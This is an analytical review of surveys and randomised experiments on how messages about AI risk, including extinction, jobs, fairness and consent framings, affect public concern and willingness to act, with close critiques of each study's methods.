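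Subtracting worst picks from best picks also hides how often people pick a message as best, which matters to campaigners. Suppose people pick one message as best in 35% of its showings and as worst in 45%, while they pick another as best in 5% and worst in 15%. Both score −0.10, but the first has an enthusiastic minority, while few people favour the second. A petition needs only a minority to sign it, so an organiser would much prefer the first.

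Respondents were predicting which messages would make them most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. People aren't especially good at predicting their own activism, and the paper's focus groups give a reason to doubt these predictions in particular. Participants cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the danger to their own jobs with political action, because they thought it was up to them to retrain. The jobs theme scored best in the survey, but it may lead people to retrain rather than take political action.

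Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological explanations for why the existential risk message failed. People avoid thinking about death, they have a poor grasp of exponential growth, and they can't connect extinction with anything in their own lives. The researchers concede that they have no direct experimental evidence for these mechanisms in the case of AI. Disbelief would explain the result equally well, and so would fatalism, since someone who finds extinction terrifying and quite likely might still think a petition is a silly response. MaxDiff can't separate these explanations, although they call for very different remedies, such as an expert warning for people who don't believe in the risk and a believable plan for fatalists.

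The MaxDiff format may itself put extinction messages at a disadvantage. Rethink Priorities' study of responses to the Center for AI Safety's statement, *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, suggested that comparing AI with other major threats might provoke a backlash, though the data could not settle whether it does. MaxDiff consists entirely of comparisons. With four messages drawn at random from 18, only about one round in nine contained two or more existential-risk messages, so those messages nearly always competed with messages about jobs, children or some other theme. That suits a campaigner who is free to choose any topic, but someone who has already decided to talk about extinction would learn much more about which message to use from a MaxDiff survey in which all 18 messages were about extinction and only the complaint varied.

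Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only a few of the vast number of possible messages, and they call for more tests. Another limitation is that fieldwork ended the day before the Future of Life Institute launched its *Statement on Superintelligence*, and nearly a year before Jacob Coxon's resignation post and the executives' calls for a slowdown. Trippenbach and colleagues think global security concerns may have inflated the scores for weapons of mass destruction, though they note that the test came before Netflix released its nuclear thriller *A House of Dynamite*. If events can affect scores in this way, existential risk might score differently after the summer of 2026.

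*Messages, frames and messengers*, a communications practitioner's proposal for a public-engagement body on AI safety, takes the ranking at face value. It predicts that current AI-safety messages would also rank below messages about present-day harms among most segments of the British public. That prediction seems reasonable, but a low rank would not show whether the AI-safety messages persuade anyone.

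### Starting with jobs, hoping for safety

Even if jobs and children are the best topics, a campaigner worried about extinction still needs those topics to lead to policies that reduce that risk. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that the policies overlap. A scandal over chatbots and teenage suicide could lead legislators to require safety testing before release, independent audits, liability for developers and protection for whistleblowers, all of which would also be useful against catastrophic risks. They compare this to the environment, where separate worries about air quality, biodiversity and energy security eventually merged into one agenda.

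They acknowledge that this might not happen. Legislators might stop at age limits for chatbots, which would calm the public without giving anyone the power to inspect a frontier model. The message test didn't measure which policies people would support after reading a message about jobs, so it provides no evidence on whether voters worried about unemployment would back a ban on superintelligence.

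The strategy also draws on an earlier survey of more than 10,000 people in five countries across the US and Europe, which the Seismic Foundation's *On the Razor's Edge* presented in July 2025. Of those surveyed, 60% were concerned about AI's effect on relationships and 57% about its effect on jobs. A smaller share distrusted AI developers than in the American polls of 2026, with 42% thinking that developers did not have the public's interests and safety in mind and 33% thinking that they did.

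To find audiences for a campaign, the researchers asked fifteen questions, each answered on a slider between two opposed statements. They used principal component analysis to merge correlated answers into fewer scales, then a clustering model to sort respondents into twenty segments. They picked five segments whose members were more inclined to civic action and also worried more about aspects of AI or felt that their own jobs were exposed. The paper focuses on two of these. "Tech-Positive Urbanites" are educated, politically active people who use AI a lot and fear for their jobs. "World Guardians" are richer and slightly older, distrust AI developers, and worry more about society than about themselves.

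The paper calls these two segments particularly receptive to messages about everyday harms, but this is an inference from the survey. The account of the MaxDiff results breaks them down by characteristics such as age, gender, parenthood and vote, not by segment. The researchers also picked the segments partly because the people in them were worried and active, so they were bound to look like good prospects.

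The survey work contains hints of the complaints the message test left out. Respondents saw technological change as something that happens to them, a view that is close to "nobody asked us" and that Trippenbach and colleagues connect with grievance and alienation. In a focus group of Tech-Positive Urbanites, a participant from Illinois complained that rich people and "tech bros" see only dollar signs in AI, which is the first half of the fairness complaint. Neither remark was about extinction, and the researchers don't seem to have turned either into one of their tactics.

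### Quotations without their authors

In January 2026, the Institute for Family Studies surveyed almost 6,200 Americans, in a national sample plus larger samples from Florida, Kentucky, Louisiana, Michigan, Tennessee and Utah. Respondents read statements about AI by five public figures, in random order and without the figures' names, and said whether they agreed.

| Source of the statement | Main claim | Agree |
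|---|---|---|
| Pope Leo XIV | AI's builders must cultivate moral discernment and design for justice, solidarity and reverence for life | 60% |
| Senator Josh Hawley | AI works against the working man and serves a rich elite | 44% |
| Sam Altman, head of OpenAI | Faster scientific progress will bring enormous gains in quality of life | 38% |
| David Sacks, White House AI adviser | The US must cut red tape so that its companies win | 35% |
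| Marc Andreessen, AI investor | AI may be the best thing civilization has created, and developing it is a moral obligation | 32% |

Hawley's statement, which describes AI as "operating to install a rich and powerful elite", is the closest to a fairness framing. Fewer than half of voters agreed with it, 12 points more than agreed with Andreessen's but only 6 more than agreed with Altman's. However, fewer than 24% can have disagreed with it, because the institute reports that Leo's and Hawley's statements had the highest net agreement, and Altman's had a net score of +20, with 18% disagreeing.

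Agreement with Hawley's statement reflects more than dislike of AI. In the same survey, 71% of voters called AI either concerning or a big threat, so at least 27% of voters held one of those views and still did not agree with Hawley. They were judging something about the statement itself, but we can't tell which part. In a few lines, Hawley claims that AI attacks the worker's liberty and worth, enriches an elite, and undermines both American ideals and America itself. Someone who agrees about the elite may reject the other claims.

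The five statements differ in so many other ways that we can learn little about any single argument from their ranking. Leo's is about what builders ought to do, and even an executive at an AI company could easily agree that people should have good morals. Like the recklessness framing, it is about care, but it doesn't accuse anyone of being careless. Hawley's is a sweeping claim about what AI is already doing. Altman's is a forecast, Sacks's is a policy, and Andreessen's combines a superlative with a moral duty. Their tone ranges from pastoral to furious. To learn whether the remark about an elite affects how people rate Hawley's statement, a researcher would have to change only that sentence, for instance to say that AI's builders are gambling with the lives of people who never agreed to it.

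Removing the names was sensible, because otherwise people would partly have been rating the Pope rather than his statement. But it limits what a campaigner can conclude from the result. The Institute for Family Studies' *Trump Voters in Red States Oppose AI Accelerationism*, a short summary of the same survey, accurately reports that voters agree more strongly with statements by Leo and Hawley than with one by Andreessen. The voters didn't know who had made the statements, though, and a Democrat who agreed with Hawley's statement might well reject it with his name attached.

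None of the five statements is about extinction. The closest is Andreessen's, in which he denies that AI is a risk to fear. The 31% who disagreed with it could have been objecting to almost any part of it.

### Candidates and fines

In a randomised experiment within the same survey, the Institute for Family Studies told each respondent about one candidate in their district for the 2026 elections. It randomly varied the candidate's party (Democrat or Republican) and which of three positions the candidate held: making AI companies liable for harms to children, limiting the states' power to regulate AI, or speeding up permits for power generation for AI data centers. Respondents then said whether this made them more or less likely to vote for the candidate. Roughly 1,000 people saw each of the six versions, if the groups were equal in size.

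Harris voters and Trump voters both favored candidates who would make companies liable. Limits on state regulation were less popular. Republican-aligned voters nationally were fairly neutral about them, but those in Michigan and Louisiana were very willing to turn against a candidate who supported them. The institute, which had campaigned against those limits, advises treating people's reports about switching votes with skepticism. Random assignment makes the comparison between positions fair, but people may not vote the way they say they will.

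The experiment compared policies, not the arguments for them. It also linked liability to children, one of the two themes that won in the MaxDiff test. A voter who likes a candidate for protecting children may have no opinion about whether AI companies should be liable for a catastrophe.

Another part of the survey speaks to that. The institute described five cases of harm and asked whether the company should face "major financial fines or penalties":

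- An AI convinces a depressed teenager to commit suicide: 70% in favor.
- An AI gives instructions to a terrorist: 70%.
- An AI goes rogue and shuts down a power plant: 69%.
- An AI causes a major error in a legal case: 58%.
- An AI gives a student incorrect study help: 43%.

The rogue AI case did as well as the suicide case, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that loss of control fails to move people because it is abstract. However, a power plant going dark is easier to picture than the end of humanity, and people were judging penalties one case at a time instead of picking the more compelling story. Still, the result suggests that a message's concreteness is separate from its topic. Campaigners could make messages about losing control of AI as concrete as any about jobs, but the three existential-risk messages in the Seismic test don't show how well that would work.

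### Billionaires as the common enemy

*UK Compass* compared a pro-business message with one that presented AI regulation as a way to rein in the power of tech billionaires. YouGov surveyed 2,911 adults in Britain in December 2025 (an effective base of 2,774 after weighting). Even among supporters of Reform UK, a party of the populist right, a majority preferred the anti-billionaire message. The report describes it as the only frame tested that appeals to both Reform voters and supporters of the left-wing Greens, the two parties to which Labour was losing voters.

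This seems to contradict the MaxDiff test, in which inequality was one of the losing themes. The results probably differ mostly because the British survey compared an attack on the rich with a defence of business, while the American one compared it with messages about children and jobs. An argument can beat the opposing side's case and still lose to another argument on its own side, so it matters to campaigners which comparison a study made. *UK Compass* doesn't show that an attack on billionaires would beat a warning about extinction, because extinction wasn't the alternative.

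The finding fits what people in Britain believe about who gains from AI. In the same survey, 68% said AI will primarily benefit "the wealthiest households and corporations", while 10% said it would benefit the working or middle class. The report describes the 68% as believing that ordinary people will bear the costs, but the question as reported is about benefits. In the focus groups, the costs participants had in mind were lost pay and dependence on technology, not death.

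The report makes a similar leap about consent. It says that the public feels overtaken by "a technology it did not ask for", alongside figures showing that 65% think AI is developing too fast and 2% think it is too slow. People can find the pace too fast without feeling that anyone should have asked them first, so the consent complaint is the report's interpretation of a question about speed.

Diffusion also ran dial tests in which people rated the persuasiveness of five policy messages from 0 to 100. Messages on concrete policies, such as copyright protection, infrastructure investment and safeguards for workers, scored between 71 and 76. The best ones named a specific actor, a tangible consequence and a clear remedy. A hopeful message with no named actor or concrete plan did well while people were listening, but its ratings fell sharply when they reflected on it, and it divided them by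 party.

That last result is a warning about dial tests in general, because a campaigner who looked only at the live ratings would have kept the hopeful message. The advice about structure is more tentative, because the successful messages all had a named actor, a consequence and a remedy, and five messages are too few to show which of these made the difference. If the named actor matters most, consent and recklessness messages have an advantage over expected-value messages, which usually don't include anyone to blame. If the remedy matters most, any of them could do well by ending with a believable demand.

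### Populism about profits

The most openly partisan evidence comes from Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America’s Affordability Crisis*, a slide deck from 2026. The firm asked large online samples of Americans to choose between pairs of statements. Three of the questions concern power and gain:

| Preferred statement | Alternative | Everyone | Trump voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Things in America are rigged for the elite" | Things are mostly fair, and people who work hard can get ahead | 64% to 26% | 41% to 47% |
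| Government should help workers who lose jobs to AI, even if that limits tech companies' profits | Government should help tech companies to keep innovating and outcompete the world, even if they profit while eliminating American jobs | 58% to 20% | 50% to 24% |
| "Tech companies should not be able to make unlimited profits from AI" and should pay for the jobs it eliminates | Tech companies should profit as much as the free market allows | 55% to 24% | 46% to 30% |

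The first question went to 6,265 people on 8–9 December 2025 and the other two to 6,594 people on 11 March 2026. Trump voters rejected the general claim that the country is rigged, but sided with workers against tech companies on both AI questions. Like the Reform voters in *UK Compass*, they seem more willing to side against tech companies than against elites in general.

The wording of the question about the government's priorities favored the option of putting workers first. Choosing it meant that tech companies, which few respondents own, would lose some profit, whereas choosing innovation meant that Americans would lose their jobs. A tougher test would have given the worker option a downside that ordinary people would feel, such as higher prices or falling behind China.

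On 10 March, Blue Rose Research separately asked 2,716 people how much they trust leaders in government and technology who say that AI will create economic productivity that benefits everyone. Of those asked, 36% trusted the statement at least somewhat and 56% distrusted it. This is useful to anyone making a fairness argument, because the standard reply is that everyone will share in the gains, and most people don't believe it.

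The deck's strongest evidence is a pooled analysis of survey experiments, run between January 2025 and March 2026, on more than 1,000 videos in the style of social media posts. The firm estimated how much each video raised support for Democrats. Videos that combined AI with economic populism raised support more than videos on other topics. These estimates measure how much the videos changed people's support, which MaxDiff scores do not.

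The example script opens with a forecast that AI will eliminate 75% of jobs within five years and says that corporations want to "fire everyone, keep all the profits, and leave you with nothing". It promises a guaranteed job with income protection up to $250,000, guaranteed healthcare and protection against losing one's home, all paid for by the corporations and billionaires who profit from AI. The script includes an actor, a consequence and a remedy, which is consistent with the results of the British dial tests.

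The message is about fairness because a few people gain at everyone else's expense, but the harms it describes are unemployment and foreclosure. It doesn't mention extinction or any measure to make AI safer. The outcome is also a poor measure of policy support, because the promise of free healthcare could make a viewer favor Democrats more without making them more worried about AI.

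## Randomised experiments on warnings about AI

Blue Rose Research ran experiments instead of asking people which video they preferred, so it could estimate how much its videos raised support for Democrats. Several teams have run randomised experiments on warnings about AI. Their results suggest that reading about existential risk makes people somewhat more likely to believe that AI could cause a catastrophe, without making them care much less about present harms.

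Nobody appears to have published an experiment that randomly assigns consent, fairness or recklessness messages about AI extinction risk and compares them with a message about probabilities and stakes. Existing experiments therefore provide only indirect evidence about which kind of message a campaigner should use.

### What random assignment adds

Suppose a pollster finds that 70% of people who read Jacob Coxon's resignation post support a pause in AI development, against 50% of people who didn't read it. The post may have persuaded some readers, but its readers probably already followed AI news more closely, and worried people are more likely to click on a warning. The pollster can adjust for age, education and party, but not for differences that nobody measured. A MaxDiff ranking doesn't compare people who saw a message with people who saw none.

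Each person has two possible answers to a question about a pause: the answer they would give after reading the post, Y(1), and the answer they would give without reading it, Y(0). The effect on that person is Y(1) − Y(0). Nobody can observe it, because each person either reads the post or doesn't. If a coin toss decides who reads it, though, readers and non-readers are alike on average in everything that came before the toss, including things the researcher never thought of. The non-readers' answers then show what the readers would have said without the post:

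average effect ≈ average answer of readers − average answer of non-readers.

The two sides are only approximately equal because random assignment can put more worried people in one group. With 750 people in each group and support near 50%, chance shifts the difference by up to 1.96 × √(0.25/750 + 0.25/750) = 0.05, or 5 percentage points, in 95 of every 100 repetitions. A smaller true effect can easily go unnoticed.

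Random assignment shows the effect of the whole message, not of its separate parts. The comparison is also no longer fair if people abandon the survey more often in one group than in another. Comparing people who read a message with people who read nothing shows whether the message works, but not whether it works better than another message.

### Headlines about existential risk

Critics of extinction warnings have long argued that they distract the public from harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions and misinformation. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this argument in three experiments. They recruited 10,800 people through Prolific, a platform that pays people to take part in research:

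- Study 1, on 1 February 2024: 3,000 Americans.
- Study 2, on 21 May 2024: 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons.
- Study 3, on 13 June 2024: 4,800 Americans.

The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of four groups. One group read five headlines about existential risks from AI, each with a short introductory text. A second group read five headlines about AI's immediate risks, a third read five about its benefits, and a control group read none. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that all three sets would sound alike. "Existential" is broader than extinction here, because the researchers describe a narrative in which AI escapes human control with potentially catastrophic consequences.

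Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits on up to three measures. Capability was how likely they thought it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" a problem. Likelihood was whether they thought it would happen within ten years, and impact was how significant they thought it would be if it did.

The researchers give a P-value for each effect, which is the probability of seeing a difference at least that large if the headlines did nothing. They preregistered 69 hypotheses, recording them before collecting the data. With that many tests, about 69 × 0.05 = 3.5 would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance even if the headlines had no effect, so the researchers also give P-values adjusted for the number of tests. The intervals in this table are approximate, calculated from each effect and its unadjusted P-value. Where the published P-value rounds to 0.00,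 the table gives the widest interval consistent with that rounding.

| Rating | Study | Scale | Effect of existential headlines | Approximate 95% interval | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | 0.08 to 0.48 | below 0.005 |
| Capability to cause existential harm | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.08 to 0.42 | 0.01 |
| Capability to cause existential harm | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.01 to 0.61 | 0.25 |
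| Capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | 0.05 to 0.31 | below 0.005 |
| Capability to cause immediate harm | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.02 to 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Capability to cause immediate harm | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | −0.11 to 0.39 | 0.56 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | −0.71 to −0.13 | 0.051 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | −0.18 to 0.40 | 0.67 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.03 to 0.69 | 0.37 |
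| Likelihood of immediate harm | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | −0.18 to 0.32 | 0.71 |

The existential headlines raised the existential ratings modestly. The increase was 0.28 points on a five-point scale, or 7% of the distance from the bottom to the top. The average would rise by the same amount if 28 of every 100 readers moved up one point and the rest didn't move. On the ten-point scale, the increase was about 3% of the distance, and the evidence for it is weak after the adjustment.

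The article reports effects on existential harm only for the capability question, which is ambiguous. Hoes and Gilardi realised after Study 1 that participants might be confusing how likely a harm was with how bad it would be, so they added the two other ratings. A reader of the headlines could also decide that AI is able to destroy humanity without deciding that it probably will. These experiments are good evidence that warnings make a catastrophe seem more possible, but weaker evidence that they raise the probability people assign to it.

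These results mostly count against the distraction argument. Six of the seven estimates for immediate harms are positive, so if anything the existential headlines also made people slightly more worried about present harms. The exception is the fall in perceived impact in Study 2, which fell just short of significance at the 5% level after adjustment and didn't recur in Study 3. A simple average of the two impact estimates is about −0.16 on a ten-point scale, so we can't rule out a small distraction effect, though a large one looks unlikely.

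In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, a summary for the public, Hoes says that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones. The data would not support a much stronger claim. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as human, adds that the experiments concern individuals. Even if extinction warnings don't make people who read headlines neglect present harms, they might still have that effect on a minister or a foundation with a fixed budget.

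Participants in Study 3 rated the impact of existential risks, if they came about, roughly the same as the impact of immediate risks and of benefits. Taken literally, the ratings mean that participants thought a catastrophe for humanity would be about as significant as biased software. The ten-point scale may explain this, since someone who rates bias an 8 can rate extinction no higher than 10, even if they think it is a million times worse. Still, an expected-value message needs an audience that sees an enormous difference in stakes, and these ratings don't show that participants saw one. Experiments on the badness of extinction and on future generations address this more directly.

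The results also partly answer a question left open by Trippenbach and colleagues' MaxDiff test. Warnings about existential risk can change beliefs even though people don't choose them as the most compelling messages. Whether they build a movement depends on what people do afterwards. Hoes and Gilardi asked some participants about signing a petition for responsible AI development and about support for AI governance, but their article concentrates on the three ratings. They also compared topics rather than complaints, so they didn't test whether reading that companies had failed to ask the public has a different effect from reading only about the danger.

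### Fear and hope

For a master's dissertation at the University of Oxford, a student randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to a control group or to read one of three articles. All three articles explained that AI was advancing rapidly and could lead to catastrophe if bad actors misused it or it got out of control, but they differed in tone. The fear article covered only the risks, the hope article emphasised promising efforts to reduce them, and the mixed article moved from fear to hope.

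The fear article raised perceived existential risk the most, followed by the mixed article and then the hope article. On a scale from 1 (extremely low) to 7 (extremely high), 2% of the control group chose 7, compared with 9% of those who read the fear article. If the four groups had about 300 people each, the 95% interval for that difference runs from about 3 to 11 percentage points. The fear article also cut the share choosing 1 to a third of the control group's, so it affected sceptics as well as people already inclined to worry.

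The fear article raised support the most for a six-month pause in some AI development. Average support for a federal agency that would regulate AI as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines was highest among people who read the hope article. But all three articles raised support for the agency above the control group's level, and the differences among the three were not statistically significant. People sometimes summarise these results as fear raising concern and hope raising support for regulation, but the evidence for the part about hope is weak.

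The student also asked readers what they had felt, and those who felt more fear supported regulation more, whichever article they had read. The hope article produced less fear, but it seems to have made up for this by being more credible and by persuading readers that regulation would work. This is consistent with fatalism being the reason existential-risk messages scored poorly on MaxDiff. If so, a consent message and an expected-value message might both gain from a believable account of how a pause would be enforced, and a test that included this account in only one of them would not be a fair comparison.

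That explanation has less support than the comparison between articles, because the study randomised which article people read but not who became frightened or found the article credible. For example, a person who trusts government may find regulation more promising and support it more, whatever the article says. The student called the work highly imperfect and warned of having tested too many things without firm hypotheses. The study also used only one article for each tone, so any other difference between the articles could have contributed to the results.

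Messages about consent or recklessness are closest in tone to the fear article, but they also invite anger, and angry readers may be more willing to act than frightened ones. The experiment did not include an angry article.

### Stories about one victim

An expected-value message presents victims as a number, such as 80 million expected deaths. Psychologists have often found that people respond more strongly to one identifiable person in need than to a large group. Another team tested whether this holds for AI risks, with 1,794 people recruited through Prolific in the US, the UK and Australia. The researchers wrote two versions of a short story for each of several harms, including facial recognition bias, deepfakes, harmful chatbots and AI-designed chemical weapons. One version was about an individual victim, and the other used statistics to describe the scale of the problem. Participants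 reported their concern about AI risks before and after reading one story.

Concern rose after every kind of story. Afterwards, it was 0.06 of a point higher among people who had read about an individual than among people who had read statistics (p = 0.016). The approximate 95% interval runs from 0.01 to 0.11, so the difference is probably real but very small. Random assignment supports only this comparison, because there was no group without a story. Part of the general rise could therefore have come from answering the same questions twice.

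Participants found the stories about individuals more vivid, and the researchers estimate that vividness accounts for 0.04 of the 0.06. The remaining 0.02 could easily be due to chance. The most compelling story was about a person harmed by a nerve agent that AI had designed. That story was hypothetical, while the others came from news reports, so a story can be compelling even if it didn't happen.

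This last result is encouraging for anyone who wants to make extinction concrete, since extinction has no past victims to interview. A campaigner could describe one family on the day an AI system kills them, without mentioning 8 billion people. But the nerve agent story concerns a weapon readers already understand. The researchers did not test a story about AI escaping control and killing everyone, which readers might find far-fetched even if it were vivid.

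The study gives a slight reason to think expected-value messages will do worse than messages about a person, but no reason to prefer consent messages over fairness messages. A consent message addresses the reader, who is an identifiable person, but it can be as abstract as a statistic if it never describes what would happen to them.

Warnings about less than catastrophic harms can also affect views on policy. In an online experiment on AI's environmental impact, negative messages increased support for regulation and reduced support for subsidies, while positive ones did the opposite. It made little difference whether the message came from a scientist or a journalist. *Effects of Framing and Identity Cues in Science Communication* presents two preregistered German experiments on trust in AI as a source of scientific information. They compared risk framing with progress framing, in a news-style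 article and in a conversation with a chatbot. This kind of trust is different from support for AI development, since someone could trust a chatbot's facts and still want its maker to stop building more powerful systems.

### Fairness, power and consent in messages about bias

The nearest thing to an experiment on the three complaints is about biased AI. *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026), from the FrameWorks Institute, a nonprofit that studies how to communicate about social issues, describes three waves of experiments that the institute ran between July 2022 and March 2023. The waves tested 6, 12 and 14 messages on 1,557, 2,931 and 3,379 participants, 7,867 American adults in all. The institute randomly assigned participants either to a short message, which they had to keep on the screen for at least 30 seconds, or to a control group with no message. If the groups within each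 wave were equal in size, each had about 225 people.

Most of the messages were definitions of AI, metaphors or appeals to values such as fairness, rights and justice. Some of them resemble the complaints that campaigners make about extinction:

- Two messages claimed that America's system is rigged. One described it as "rigged to benefit a few people at the expense of the many" and the other blamed corporations that put profits over people. These are close to the fairness framing.
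- Two messages said that companies collect and use personal data "often without our full knowledge, understanding, or consent". This is the consent complaint applied to data instead of danger.
- A message criticising the status quo accused companies of using "low standards or irresponsible programming practices". This is close to the recklessness framing.

The rigged-system and data messages were in the same wave, so the researchers could have compared them fairly with each other. All of these messages also mentioned harm to Black, Brown and low-income communities, and most demanded accountability or regulation.

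However, the institute's published graphs show effects only for the messages behind its recommendations: that AI trained on biased data gives biased results, that humans are involved at every stage, and that AI echoes or amplifies society's biases. The graphs omit the rigged-system, data, fairness, rights and justice messages, which may have had a weaker effect or none, or may have backfired. Their absence from the recommendations is a mild reason to doubt that they did extremely well, but it's no basis for ranking them.

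One published result comes close to isolating the effect of a complaint about power. It compared two messages that used the metaphor of an echo. One said that we live in a biased society and that AI's results often echo its biases. The other said that we live in an unbalanced society, where the powerful have lots of control and everyone else has very little, and that AI echoes the interests of the powerful. Compared with the control group, the message about power raised agreement that biased generative AI causs harm by 6.5%, and the message without power raised it by 1.75%. Only the 6.5% increase was statistically significant.

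The message that mentioned power had nearly four times the effect of the one that didn't, but the difference could be due to chance. The institute compared each message with the control group, and finding that only one effect was significant doesn't show that the two differ significantly from each other. If individual answers on the 100-point scale had a standard deviation of 20 points, chance could produce a difference of up to 3.7 points between two groups of 225. The gap between the messages was about 3 points if the control group averaged 65.

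Picking out the most successful messages can also exaggerate their effects. In the third wave, 14 messages and five sets of outcomes allow 70 comparisons with the control group, about as many as Hoes and Gilardi had hypotheses, but FrameWorks Institute describes no adjustment for the number of tests. The effects in its graphs, the largest of which is about 7%, are probably larger than a repeat experiment would find.

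All of these published effects are on people's understanding of AI, such as whether they believe it can be unbiased or can work without humans. The institute also measured support for policies and how much people cared about the issue. The effect on support would be more useful to a campaigner, because a message can teach people that AI reflects the interests of the powerful without making them want a law.

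Bias also differs from extinction in ways that affect the fairness and consent complaints. The institute's fairness message was about some communities getting less than others. When everyone faces the same danger, the unfairness is between the public and the few who profit, so the rigged-system messages would probably transfer better. People are used to companies asking for permission to use their data, but not to being asked to accept a risk of extinction, so the request may seem strange. People can also accept that software discriminates today without believing in a future catastrophe, so success with a message about bias wouldn't show that a consent message can overcome disbelief in extinction.

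### Political warnings about jobs

A campaigner may raise support for government action and still end up with fewer signatures. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, measured both outcomes in an experiment with 11,418 people in the US, Germany and Italy. It ran from 10 October to 4 November 2024. A control group of 3,304 people read nothing. The others read one of three statements by a fictitious politician about AI and automation:

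- In the optimistic statement, read by 2,773 people, the politician predicted higher productivity and new jobs and promised to promote the technology.
- In the pessimistic statement, read by 2,650, the politician predicted worse working conditions and fewer jobs and promised to protect workers.
- In the balanced statement, read by 2,691, the politician called the future uncertain, combined the good and bad predictions, and promised both kinds of policy.

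Respondents then said whether politicians should intervene on AI and automation, and whether they would sign one of three petitions that matched the statements. In the control group, 64% wanted intervention and 45% were willing to sign a petition. The effects below are in percentage points, with approximate 95% intervals:

| Statement | Wants politicians to intervene | Willing to sign a petition |
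|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 (−5.0 to −0.2) | −3.0 (−5.5 to −0.5) |
| Balanced | +4.0 (1.6 to 6.4) | −3.5 (−5.9 to −1.1) |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 (4.3 to 9.1) | No significant effect |

The paper's subtitle, "Politicizing AI Reduces Mobilization Potential", overstates the case against warnings. The pessimistic statement was as political as the optimistic and balanced ones, but it raised demand for intervention more than either. It also didn't significantly reduce willingness to sign, whereas the other two did. Campaigners who want to warn the public have more reason to worry that a warning won't add signatures than that it will reduce them.

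Even the demand for intervention was rather vague. Support for regulation, redistribution and education policies rose slightly after all three statements, including the optimistic one. The statements had clearer effects on some individual measures, such as a tax on robots, which had more support after the pessimistic statement than after the optimistic one. But people who want politicians to "intervene" don't necessarily favor a particular policy, so a campaigner seeking a pause in AI development would need to ask them about a pause.

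The petition results have a problem that random assignment doesn't solve. People who read a statement had to answer questions about it correctly before continuing, but the control group didn't. More than 40% of the readers made at least one mistake. Some may have become too tired or annoyed to sign, which would lower willingness in every group that read a statement. Perhaps the pessimistic statement did motivate people, but annoyance cancelled the gain. A control group that read and answered questions about an unrelated text would have settled this.

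Some readers may also have dropped out. The groups that read a statement were 16% to 20% smaller than the control group. The researchers may have planned this, but if they gave everyone an equal chance of joining each group, the gap suggests that many people assigned to read a statement quit. Those who remained would be the more patient ones, and so not quite comparable with the control group.

Almost 43% of all respondents said they intended to sign a petition, but only around 3% signed one on Change.org, where the petitions were hosted. The survey company had required the researchers to put the link at the very end, which probably reduced the number who signed. Of those who signed, 52% chose the balanced petition, 36% the pessimistic one and 12% the optimistic one. The researchers couldn't match signatures to the statements people had read, so the effects in the table are on intentions.

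The effects didn't last either. In a follow-up with 2,991 of the respondents about two months later, the groups did not differ detectably in demand for intervention (p = 0.80). With about 750 people per group, the follow-up could have missed an effect of 2 or 3 points, but it would probably have detected one that was still 6.7 points. In the meantime, Donald Trump had won the US presidential election and the German government had fallen, so respondents had had a lot of other politics to think about. The headline experiments by Hoes and Gilardi measured ratings only once, so they don't show whether the effects of reading an extinction warning once last any longer.

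Battiston and colleagues also found that the statements mostly affected people who had believed the opposite. For example, the rise in concern about job losses after the pessimistic statement came mainly from people who had been optimistic about AI and jobs. A warning about extinction might likewise mostly affect people who had thought AI was safe. If most of the public is already worried, the average effect across the country would then be small, even if the warning persuaded many of the rest.

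How far the results on mobilisation apply to extinction depends on what caused them. The researchers suggest that politicians avoid AI partly because nobody knows who will gain or lose from it. That explanation fits job losses, where a programmer may gain and a driver may lose, or the reverse, but not extinction, which would leave no winners. However, it is less certain that extinction will happen than that job losses will, and this uncertainty might put people off signing in the same way.

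The expected-value argument may make people less willing to sign, because an honest calculation has to include AI's benefits. The balanced politician's statement included them, and willingness to sign fell by 3.5 points after it. A consent message can leave the benefits out. This is speculation, though, because the experiment was about jobs and the balanced statement didn't mention probabilities or deaths.

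### The missing comparison

These experiments didn't directly compare appeals to consent, fairness and recklessness with expected-value arguments, and combining their results can't reliably supply that comparison. A complaint about power seemed to help the echo metaphor, individual victims did better than statistics, and a balanced statement made people less willing to sign. All three results might seem to count against expected-value arguments, but the first was about understanding bias, the second was a difference of a few hundredths of a point in concern, and the third was about petitions on jobs. Random assignment supports comparisons between groups within each experiment. It doesn't support comparing the power message in one experiment with the balanced statement in another, because the participants, questions and dates differed.

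Social Change Lab, which researches social movements, has come closest to comparing extinction warnings with other warnings about AI on an outcome that campaigners want. It argued in its funding proposal, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, that without such work AI advocates would continue to lack empirical evidence on which strategies are effective. In March 2026 it ran a preregistered, randomised trial with 3,467 British adults. According to the essay *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, the trial measured how willing people were to act on different AI harms after reading about them. Human extinction was the least mobilising, with a score of 14 out of 100.

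This result is more worrying for extinction campaigners than the American MaxDiff ranking because it measures willingness to act after reading, in another country and by another method. Both results indicate that extinction is a poor topic for mobilising the general public if campaigners can choose another. How bad the score of 14 is depends on what it measures. If it is an average rating of willingness, extinction warnings leave most people unmoved. If it comes from comparing harms with one another, it has the same limitation as a MaxDiff score.

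The essay also cites PauseAI, a group that campaigns on extinction risk, whose biggest protest, in London in February 2026, drew around 300 people. That shows the movement was small, but turnout also depends on money, organisation and how close people live to the protest. The same organisers would have to recruit for two comparable protests with different arguments before anyone could learn much about either argument from turnout.

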